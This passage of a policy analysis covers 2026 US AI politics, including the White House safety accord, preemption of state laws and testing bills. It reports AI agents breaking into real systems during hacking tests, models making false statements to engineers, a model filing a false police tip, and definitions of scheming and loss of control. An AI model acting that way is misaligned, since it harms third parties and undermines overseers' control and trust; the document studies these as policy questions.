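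The divisions were visible on 1 and 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where the United States hosted a G20 ministers' meeting on innovation. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes a contest for influence between Lutnick's Commerce Department and Kratsios's White House science office. Commerce had most of the legal powers, including authority over export controls and CAISI. A source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed Kratsios's office as a shop of "thinkers".

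Kratsios and Lutnick ran separate days. Kratsios spoke by video link with Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Lutnick's guests the next day included Huang, Altman and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Lutnick told Axios that he had invited people "only in person". Kratsios said "We're one team", and a White House spokesperson called the reports of division "fake news".

Much of this was an ordinary fight over territory rather than a debate about misalignment, but the administration also had policy decisions to make. Officials had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it. They were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks told the ministers he opposed a new regulator because there was already "a thicket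 of laws that apply to AI".

That debate made the American message abroad look inconsistent. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press the other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. US officials had not ruled out creating such bodies at home.

Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported on the argument inside the White House. According to NOWnews's summary, the risk of AI going out of control had alarmed senior officials, and Trump's aides had split into two camps, one of which wanted stronger regulation. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) adds that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails.

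If that is right, some of Trump's staff were designing guardrails in the same week that he said he was the only one AI needed. This is among the better evidence that people close to him took the danger seriously, since officials would not meet daily about something they considered a hoax. It is much weaker evidence about which danger they had in mind, because "out of control" might refer to rogue agents, to hackers or to the technology in general, and the officials had been dealing with the cyber threat from Mythos since April.

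The division continued into October. On 6 October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Trump's new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". In the earlier *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026), Gold saw little reason to think a new adviser would change how the administration talked about safety.

### Denial, distrust and a preference for existing powers

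In his "hoax" post, Trump denied the most extreme danger, the destruction of humanity, and offered no evidence beyond the comparison with his own past troubles. He did not mention the break-ins. Sacks's "panic" is a weaker claim, because people can panic about something real. Sacks's 2025 post had at least given checkable reasons, such as similar benchmark scores and frequent changes of leader, but neither does much to explain why a model ignored signs that its target was real.

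Much of the White House reply was about the people giving the warnings. Vance's Trojan horse comment repeated the regulatory capture argument he had made in Paris, this time about companies that really were asking for rules. Trump's "perfect little angel" and "negative forces" comments were also about the people giving the warnings.

The president and vice president were suspicious for opposite reasons, though. Vance suspected that the companies would gain from regulation, while Trump thought that strong regulation would bankrupt them and found it strange that they wanted it. If Trump was right, the request is good evidence that the executives were sincere, because few people ask for rules that would ruin them unless something frightens them more. Both men could be partly right, since mild rules might protect large companies while severe ones hurt everybody. The effect would then depend on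 the details of the rules, which neither man discussed.

The rest of the reply accepted that AI carries risks but objected to new regulation. The three men disagreed about who should be in charge. Trump wrote that a strong president with existing powers was enough. Sacks wanted to leave the matter to developers. Vance was open to new rules if Congress and the White House could agree on them, though Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought such a consensus "almost unimaginable this year".

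On 13 September Trump accepted the need for some regulation, but the next day he wanted no regulator other than himself. With the midterm elections seven weeks away and Democrats already attacking him over AI, he had reasons to sound confident whatever he believed. His posts are good evidence of the position he wanted voters to see, but not of what would change his mind. Vance's remarks are more useful on that question because he named two concerns, the companies' motives and China, that somebody could try to address.

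### The case for the White House view, and the critics' answer

The White House's best argument against a slowdown is competition with China. In June Sacks said that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he was right, America would lose its lead if it paused for a year and China did not. The lead may be smaller than he thought. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

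Critics answered that safety rules need not mean a pause. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the country could do so without losing the race. His argument fits some measures well, such as having an outside inspector check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet, which takes a developer very little time. It fits Amodei's full programme less well, because he wanted companies to slow down, and a slowdown by American companies alone would help Chinese ones.

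That is presumably why he also asked for an international agreement. It is unclear whether China would have accepted one. Trump wrote that Xi would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did criticise "fear-mongering" on 14 September. But Guo said it would disrupt "global AI governance", which Beijing said it wanted. Vance had told Douthat in 2025 that he didn't know whether America could pause if China would not. Sixteen months later, US officials were no closer to an answer, and they were using their G20 presidency to discourage the kind of institution that might have provided one.

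Sacks's point about self-restraint is uncomfortable for the executives because continuing to build something they call dangerous gives people reason to suspect that they are exaggerating. If Amodei really thought that rogue agents might take over the internet within six months, he could have stopped training more capable models without a law.

The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses customers and its best staff to rivals that carry on, so the danger remains and the careful company has less influence over it. Sacks applied the same reasoning to countries when he thought America should not slow down while China raced ahead. He would need to explain why it would not also apply to Anthropic if it slowed down while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. One possible explanation is that American companies can talk to one another more easily than rival governments can, and Altman and Musk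 had just said they agreed with Amodei. Even then, each company would want a way to check that the others were keeping their word, which independent oversight would provide.

A defender of the White House could also say that the break-ins support its view. They happened during tests, which exist to find such faults, they came from a mistake that engineers can fix, and the developers disclosed them. This is a fair reason not to treat them as the start of a catastrophe. But a better network configuration removes only the model's access, not the recklessness that Anthropic found in the models, which would matter more where a customer had deliberately given an agent access to the internet.

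Trump's claim about existing powers has some truth. Lutnick's letter in June led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, without any new law. But the confusion that followed is a reason to doubt that the same officials would run a new regulator well.

But those powers were poorly suited to the break-ins. Lutnick's controls governed who could use a model, whereas the developers still held the models involved in the break-ins. Criminal laws against hacking generally punish people who mean to break in, and here nobody did. Officials also cannot use any power until they know that something has happened. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. When Trump wrote two months after the tip that a strong president was the only control AI needed, the company had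 still not told the police about it.

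## September to December 2026: the voluntary accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an agreement with six AI companies about keeping their models under control. Fifteen days earlier, he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The administration calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

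### The four commitments

The one-page text sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, a company should monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

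Monitoring alignment means looking for misalignment, so Trump had signed a commitment on a subject that his June order left out. The clause about hacking is more specific, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects it to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Nobody had asked for those break-ins, so the clause is about misalignment rather than misuse.

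The commitment also applies earlier in a model's development than the June testing scheme, which covers only the weeks before release. The break-ins happened during testing, and a company that monitors its models from training onwards has a better chance of noticing such behaviour early.

The hacking clause covers only one kind of misbehaviour. A model that makes false statements to the engineers checking its work, as some have in laboratory tests, has not necessarily hacked anything. The general promise to monitor alignment would cover that, but the signatories did not define "alignment", and in the areas they listed beside it, officials mostly fear human attackers. A company could claim to have kept the promise by checking that its models refuse to help build chemical weapons. Biden's 2023 order had named "the evasion of human control or oversight", which does not appear in any of the four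 layers.

Second, each company should "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The word "empower" matters because people at OpenAI evidently could see the problem but could not make the company wait. The signatories did not specify whether the new internal teams could delay a test or a release.

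Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so the assessment may not test whether these measures are adequate. For example, if a developer plans to review one in every thousand actions its agents take, an auditor could confirm that it does so without asking whether that is enough. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

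Fourth, an independent committee of each company's board should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors and make sure problems get fixed. This would give worried employees a way to raise concerns without going through the chief executive. How well it works will depend on the board. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's directors and those of the other companies would independently review the auditors' reports, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

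The arrangement resembles the way listed American companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, staff who check them, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. That is a sensible model to copy, but Congress put much of it into law in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, and created a body to inspect the auditors. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards. AI has nothing as settled, though the six companies promised to meet regularly to write standards and best practices.

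### What binds the companies

That promise to meet is the firmest one in the accord, and the only place where the word "will" appears. Connor Martin negotiated binding agreements with companies when he was deputy director of the Treasury-led committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he pointed out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, he wrote, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The wording does not support Free Press Journal's description of the accord as mandating the four layers.

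Martin's old committee could accept an agreement only if it was effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord does not meet that standard. It has no legal force. Martin compared it to the more detailed voluntary commitments Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, so a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and possibly the president's anger. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and in principle it could treat a broken public promise on safety as deception, though the word "should" would give the company an easy defence. Trump said of harmful uses of AI, "I believe we are going to nab them." He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he left out the commission. The agencies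 he listed are good at catching criminals and spies, but no criminal was behind the break-ins that led to the hacking clause.

The meetings could still matter because of antitrust law. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking it, even if their reason is safety. In his September essay, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together. Martin thought companies might read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would not act against them, although Trump did not say so. A signature would not protect companies from lawsuits by states or private parties, and their lawyers would probably want something more explicit before they agreed to slow down.

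Even companies that want to keep the promise have commercial reasons to break it. Martin distinguished whether companies should slow down from whether they will. Money spent on making a model more reliable can't be spent on making it more capable, and so far customers have mostly paid for capability. Anthropic, which talks about safety more than its rivals do, had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on its leaked share prospectus. A company losing money that quickly will find it hard to hold back a product for long.

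Martin may underrate the pressures that already exist. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026). He also put off selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". Nobody had ordered the halt or the delay. But the break-ins had put OpenAI under unusual public scrutiny that month, and restraint that depends on bad publicity may not last once coverage fades.

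### How officials and executives described it

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Trump had promised that morning, at the launch of a government chatbot, never to "stifle the growth" of AI and had refused to back calls for guardrails.

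He could hold both positions because the companies would run the controls, not the government. He also gave a practical reason for leaving the controls to them, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. This is a poor argument for self-policing, because the difficulty of inspecting a frontier model is a better reason to hire more experts than to do without them. CAISI was already evaluating such models, and the third layer of the document Trump had just signed relies on outsiders being able to assess a company's controls.

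*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. He has also denied that AI will lead to a "Skynet" outcome, a reference to the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He prefers to rely on legal liability and competition to keep companies careful.

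Vance's denial was about Skynet, the easiest version of loss of control to deny, so it shows little about whether he worries that an agent will mistake a real company for a test exercise. The hacking clause addresses that problem.

Liability is a serious alternative to regulation, and a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how well it works. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access and fraud, and argue that the company is responsible even if its model acted autonomously. If they win, every developer will have a financial reason to keep its agents under control, without officials having to write rules on how to do it.

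But courts act after the damage and often take years. Companies also can't easily predict what they will owe. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who runs a centre on internet and society at Harvard, agrees with Vance about the value of liability, but told NPR that regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers were also necessary.

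Pascal's last point is a problem for the other half of Vance's view. Competition can reward a company that customers trust more, as Huang suggested at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned". But this incentive is weaker when the people harmed are not customers. The owner of a hacked website cannot punish the AI developer by taking their business elsewhere if they were never its customer.

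The accord has no legal force, but it might make liability work a little better, and that may be its most useful legal effect. American courts often look at what an industry considers good practice when deciding whether a company was careless. Six leading companies have now signed a statement that a responsible developer should have an outside auditor, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use that statement against any of them that did not have one.

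In a post on X, Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to take charge of safety themselves. Basu thought Sacks was treating the accord as if the job were done. This fits what Sacks had argued two weeks earlier. Amodei signed the accord but stressed that it was only "a start". He said that AI had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, who had not joined the calls for a slowdown, also told reporters that "this is a start", after explaining that the companies might do more later.

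The text leaves room for both readings. Sacks can point to the signatories' commitment to the measures for now, and Amodei can point to their acceptance that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Since both Amodei and a libertarian think tank can welcome the agreement, it probably does not require much of anyone yet.

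### A new official name for AI

Also on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it did not change any company's duties.

The change does make the subject harder to discuss. Most forecasts of human extinction concern superintelligence as researchers use the word, to mean AI far beyond human ability. Officials now also use it for the chatbot that Trump launched that morning to help people find government services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Americans might soon use the chatbot to apply for their first passport. An official who wants to warn colleagues about superintelligence in the older sense must first explain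 which sense they mean.

Trump seems to have meant "super intelligence" as praise, since he considers the technology bigger than the industrial revolution. There is no good evidence that he chose the term to obscure the risks. It may even backfire, because a voter who hears that the government is using super intelligence could reasonably ask who controls it.

### China

In the week before the accord, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Bessent proposed a warning system. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. Neither side would have to slow its AI development or reveal how its models work.

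Trump wanted little more than that. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters on 29 September, describing the race as one with a winner, a loser and no second place. His reasoning makes sense if the main danger is that China catches up, because a leading country has little to gain from helping its rival.

It makes less sense for misalignment. The country with the most capable models will probably be the first to encounter their most serious faults, so a lead over China exposes America to them sooner. Some safety research is also worth sharing with a rival. If Chinese developers learned how to stop their agents from breaking into other people's systems, American companies would benefit too.

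Trump's position also rules out one answer to Vance's earlier question of whether America could pause if China would not. Each government would need a way to check the other's conduct before it could trust a pause, and joint safety work would be one of the less threatening ways to develop that. An incident channel is a modest start, but it deals with accidents after they happen.

### Clayton's task force and the government's testers

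On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name somebody to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. Five days later he chose Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton supervises the spy agencies, which suits a government worried about hackers and China. His earlier job as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission may be more useful here, because he was responsible for the rules on company disclosure and auditing that the accord closely resembles.

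His colleagues may make the work harder. The force is now responsible for an agreement that Amodei signed, but two of its members, Michael and Bessent, acted against Anthropic in March. Companies will be slower to report their own failures to officials who might use the reports in an old dispute.

The people in government who best understand the models work at CAISSI. The centre formally answers to Lutnick, but ABC News reported that its staff answer informally to the White House. This could help in an emergency, because a tester who found a model evading its controls could reach the president's advisers within hours. It also makes the centre's findings easier to doubt. If a report criticises one company and spares another, outsiders will want to know whether the scientists or the president's staff made that choice, and informal instructions leave little record. Chowdhury had worried in May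 that evaluations would become a political tool, and the reported arrangement gives her more reason to worry.

Officials also asked developers not to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed the request. If they had persisted, the companies would have lost one of the few government testers better funded than CAISSI. British testers had already reported an incident involving Claude, separate from the four that Anthropic disclosed by September. A second government testing the same models can catch problems the first one misses, and it has less reason to care which American company the White House favours.

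### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reuters listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

These dates are an improvement on the September text. Nobody could prove that a company had failed to "believe" something, but on 1 January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. The commitments are still voluntary, so the likely penalty for missing a deadline is still embarrassment, though the embarrassment will be greater if the other five companies have met it.

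The minimum standards matter more than the auditors, because they could stop a company from passing an audit by following its own weak rules. A useful standard for agents might require a developer to confirm that a hacking test has no connection to the internet, and to stop the test if the model finds evidence that its targets are real. Either rule would have applied to the break-ins Anthropic disclosed. But the September text left the standards to meetings of the companies, and a minimum that six competitors can all accept may be no stricter than the least careful of them wants. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what those auditors will measure.

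## Congress and the fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so states have written their own. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web (2026). Many deal with particular uses of AI, such as faked videos, but California, New York and Illinois have laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models. The think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones that passed mostly followed what companies were already doing.

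The administration and its allies in Congress tried repeatedly to stop the states through preemption, in which federal action blocks or overrides state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving federal money so that it could stay in a budget bill. He tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The ban would have affected nearly 100 state AI laws, and Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

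Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium their top priority, and Sacks and Kratsios backed it, Bloomberg Government reported. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reports that it exempted laws on children's safety and people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal during an all-night session and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to delete the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

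The opposition was weaker than that count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Two days earlier, a five-year moratorium had seemed like it might pass.

The senators' reasons had little to do with misalignment. Republican opponents talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025), and Axios (2025) reported that some worried about losing popular internet grants. Cantwell gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

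Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the House bill in May. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. Her main complaint was about states' rights, but she also argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

### The December order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in". On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

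A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave Lutnick 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

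Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, that some states were forcing ideological bias into models, and that some were regulating beyond their borders. The first is a good argument against state AI laws in general, but a weaker one against California's frontier law, which applies only to developers of very large models and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Trump singled out only one law, Colorado's on discrimination by algorithms.

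He did not mention catastrophic risk, but his instructions to Lutnick covered it indirectly. The list had to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. State frontier laws work mainly by requiring companies to report serious incidents and publish how they test for dangers, so a broad reading of that instruction would put their main requirements on the list.

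Trump also promised that the federal law he wanted would leave state child-safety laws alone. This exception applied only to his proposal to Congress, not the lawsuits, but lobbyists soon used it to distinguish acceptable bills from unacceptable ones. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that a Tennessee bill's rules on catastrophic risk fell "well outside any child safety exception".

### The legislative framework of March 2026

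The White House published its proposal to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March. It is a short list of recommendations on children, electricity prices, copyright, free speech, jobs and state laws. The recommendations are not binding, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out.

Only one bullet point addresses frontier models. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what these models can do and to plan, with developers' help, for any concerns. The recommendation is compatible with worrying about misalignment, but it does not require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

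The last part of the framework would bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the grounds that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is the administration's best argument for preemption. A model trained in California can break into a computer in Ohio, and Ohio's legislature has little influence over how the developer trains it. But the same reasoning supports federal rules, and the White House also asked Congress not to create a new body to write them. If Congress had followed both recommendations, no government would have had clear responsibility for the safety of frontier development.

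States could still have enforced their general laws, such as those on fraud, against AI companies. But the White House wanted to stop states from punishing a developer for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving its model. That would protect developers in many cases of misuse, though it might not help a developer whose model did something harmful that nobody asked for, since there would be no third party to blame.

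Congress was slow to take up the framework. In April Bloomberg Government reported that a national standard was unlikely to pass that year because the Iran war, government funding and the midterm elections were competing for attention. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), written for universities, predicted that the parts on child safety and job training would move faster than preemption of state laws, on which the parties disagreed.

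### Pressure on Republican states

While Congress waited, White House officials went to the states directly, beginning with Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, had proposed a bill that would require frontier companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and give legal protection to employees who reported dangers. A Utah House committee had approved it unanimously. On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". The Republican majority leader later had the bill set aside without a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

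KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, objected publicly. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon bills on "risks at leading AI labs". They argued in the letter, which Axios quoted, that state action was consistent with conservative principles.

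A bill from Tanya Storer, a Republican state senator in Nebraska, would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for assessing and reducing "catastrophic" risks, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. Chatbot companies would have had to do the same for risks to children. A committee approved the bill 7-0, and its record lists no opponents at the hearing. Supporters included the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and an AI safety group.

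Ken Yager, also a Republican, had a similar bill in Tennessee. On 24 March he was still promoting rules for both frontier models and chatbots. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, he told a committee that the White House had phoned that morning and that he was deleting parts of the bill at its suggestion. Axios quoted him as saying that the amended bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer" and covers "only chatbots".

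Nebraska legislators also narrowed Storer's bill to cover only chatbots. Sources told Axios that officials had pressed both states to weaken or abandon their bills. A source familiar with the administration's side described the contacts as part of broader conversations about Trump's priorities. Yager's account, which he gave publicly and against his own interest, makes it hard to doubt that the White House caused the change in Tennessee.

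Both bills then died. Nebraska's legislature postponed Storer's indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Tennessee's House passed its version on 16 April, but the Senate bill was dead by 24 April, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). The White House was not solely responsible. State sessions are short, and Nebraska's governor had signed a separate chatbot law, listed in JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), three days before the legislature postponed Storer's bill. The new law already covered most of what remained in hers.

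Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, wanted to make owners and operators of AI systems responsible for the harm the systems cause. He told Mitchell of the conservative Daily Signal that two Republican colleagues had stalled his bill because they feared losing almost $90 million in broadband funds. (MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* puts the sum at $900 million.) Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI laws and lost nothing. By April he was on the eleventh draft, and he said that threats made him want to "push back even harder".

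The Wall Street Journal counted at least six Republican-led states where the White House had lobbied against AI bills, according to PYMNTS. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, noticed that officials blocked rules on frontier models but let rules on companion chatbots go ahead.

The sponsors' own arguments for their bills had made this easier. Yager told senators about families harmed by chatbots and said the bill was dear to him because "it protects children". Fiefia described a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. These are serious reasons to regulate chatbots, but they gave colleagues little reason to defend the sections on catastrophic risk once the White House offered to leave the children's sections alone.

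### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the most direct Senate bill on loss of control on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including the model's code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

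The testers would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The senators' list of such incidents includes use by foreign enemies, threats to infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and labour markets, "scheming behavior" and a "loss-of-control scenario". Scheming means that a model deceives the people in charge of it, for example by hiding what it can do or trying to avoid being shut down.

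Hawley and Blumenthal define loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Their definition covers a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms, but also one that "deviates from rules" or "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. It therefore describes misalignment, and would include the agent that ran to the wrong spot looking for a coin. This breadth is useful because testers can look for small failures before a large one happens. But the department could also end up reporting "loss of control" in almost every model it tested, and people might soon stop being alarmed by the term.

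Under the bill, a company would have to join the programme and supply the information before releasing its model, but the department could not block a model that did badly. The tests are meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licences. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization".

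*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, called the bill "an exciting step". In his office's announcement, Hawley said that Big Tech's risks were growing "unchecked" and that Congress must not put AI ahead of national security, civil liberties and labour protections. He did not mention loss of control there, though his bill defines it in seven parts. He may have thought that an appeal to workers' jobs would persuade more people.

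The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The bill had not advanced by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development, according to Roll Call and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

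House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal proposal so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. Its analysts wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

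Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI, had criticised the first draft. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Purser credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the changes and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

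The new text would stop states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would therefore displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, but states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

In return, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write minimum safety requirements within 180 days. The largest developers would have to hire a private inspection organisation licensed by the department. Its inspectors could see the company's unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The accord that Trump signed two months later also relies on outside auditors, but leaves companies to write the standards.

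The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly covers misalignment. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The ways a model could cause such an incident include "evading control" of its developer or user and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers would also have to report when a model deceived them to get around their controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

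The House bill would require developers to report a "loss of control", but its sponsors did not define the term. This matters for break-ins like those of summer 2026, which did far less than $1 billion in damage, so a developer would have to report one mainly if it counted as a loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would clearly cover a model that attacked a real company during a test. Under the House bill, the developer's lawyers could argue that the developer had remained in control because it could still switch the model off.

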